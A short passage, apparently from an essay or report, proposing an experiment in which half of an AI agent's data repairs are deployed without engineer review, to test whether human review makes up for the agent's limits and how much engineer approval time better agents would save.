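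Researchers could sort interventions into these kinds and record how long each took. They could then run an experiment on a copy of the system, deploying the agent's version of a random half of the repairs before an engineer saw it, and compare the results with those of the repairs engineers had reviewed. If the reviewed repairs worked much better, the engineers were making up for limits in the agent's ability. If there was no difference, the researchers could give engineers a fast and reliable check, such as a proof that the repair preserves the data. Engineers who had been stepping in only to check the work should then spend far less time on it. If the company still required engineers to approve every repair, better agents wouldn't remove that step, and the company would have to decide whether to keep it.
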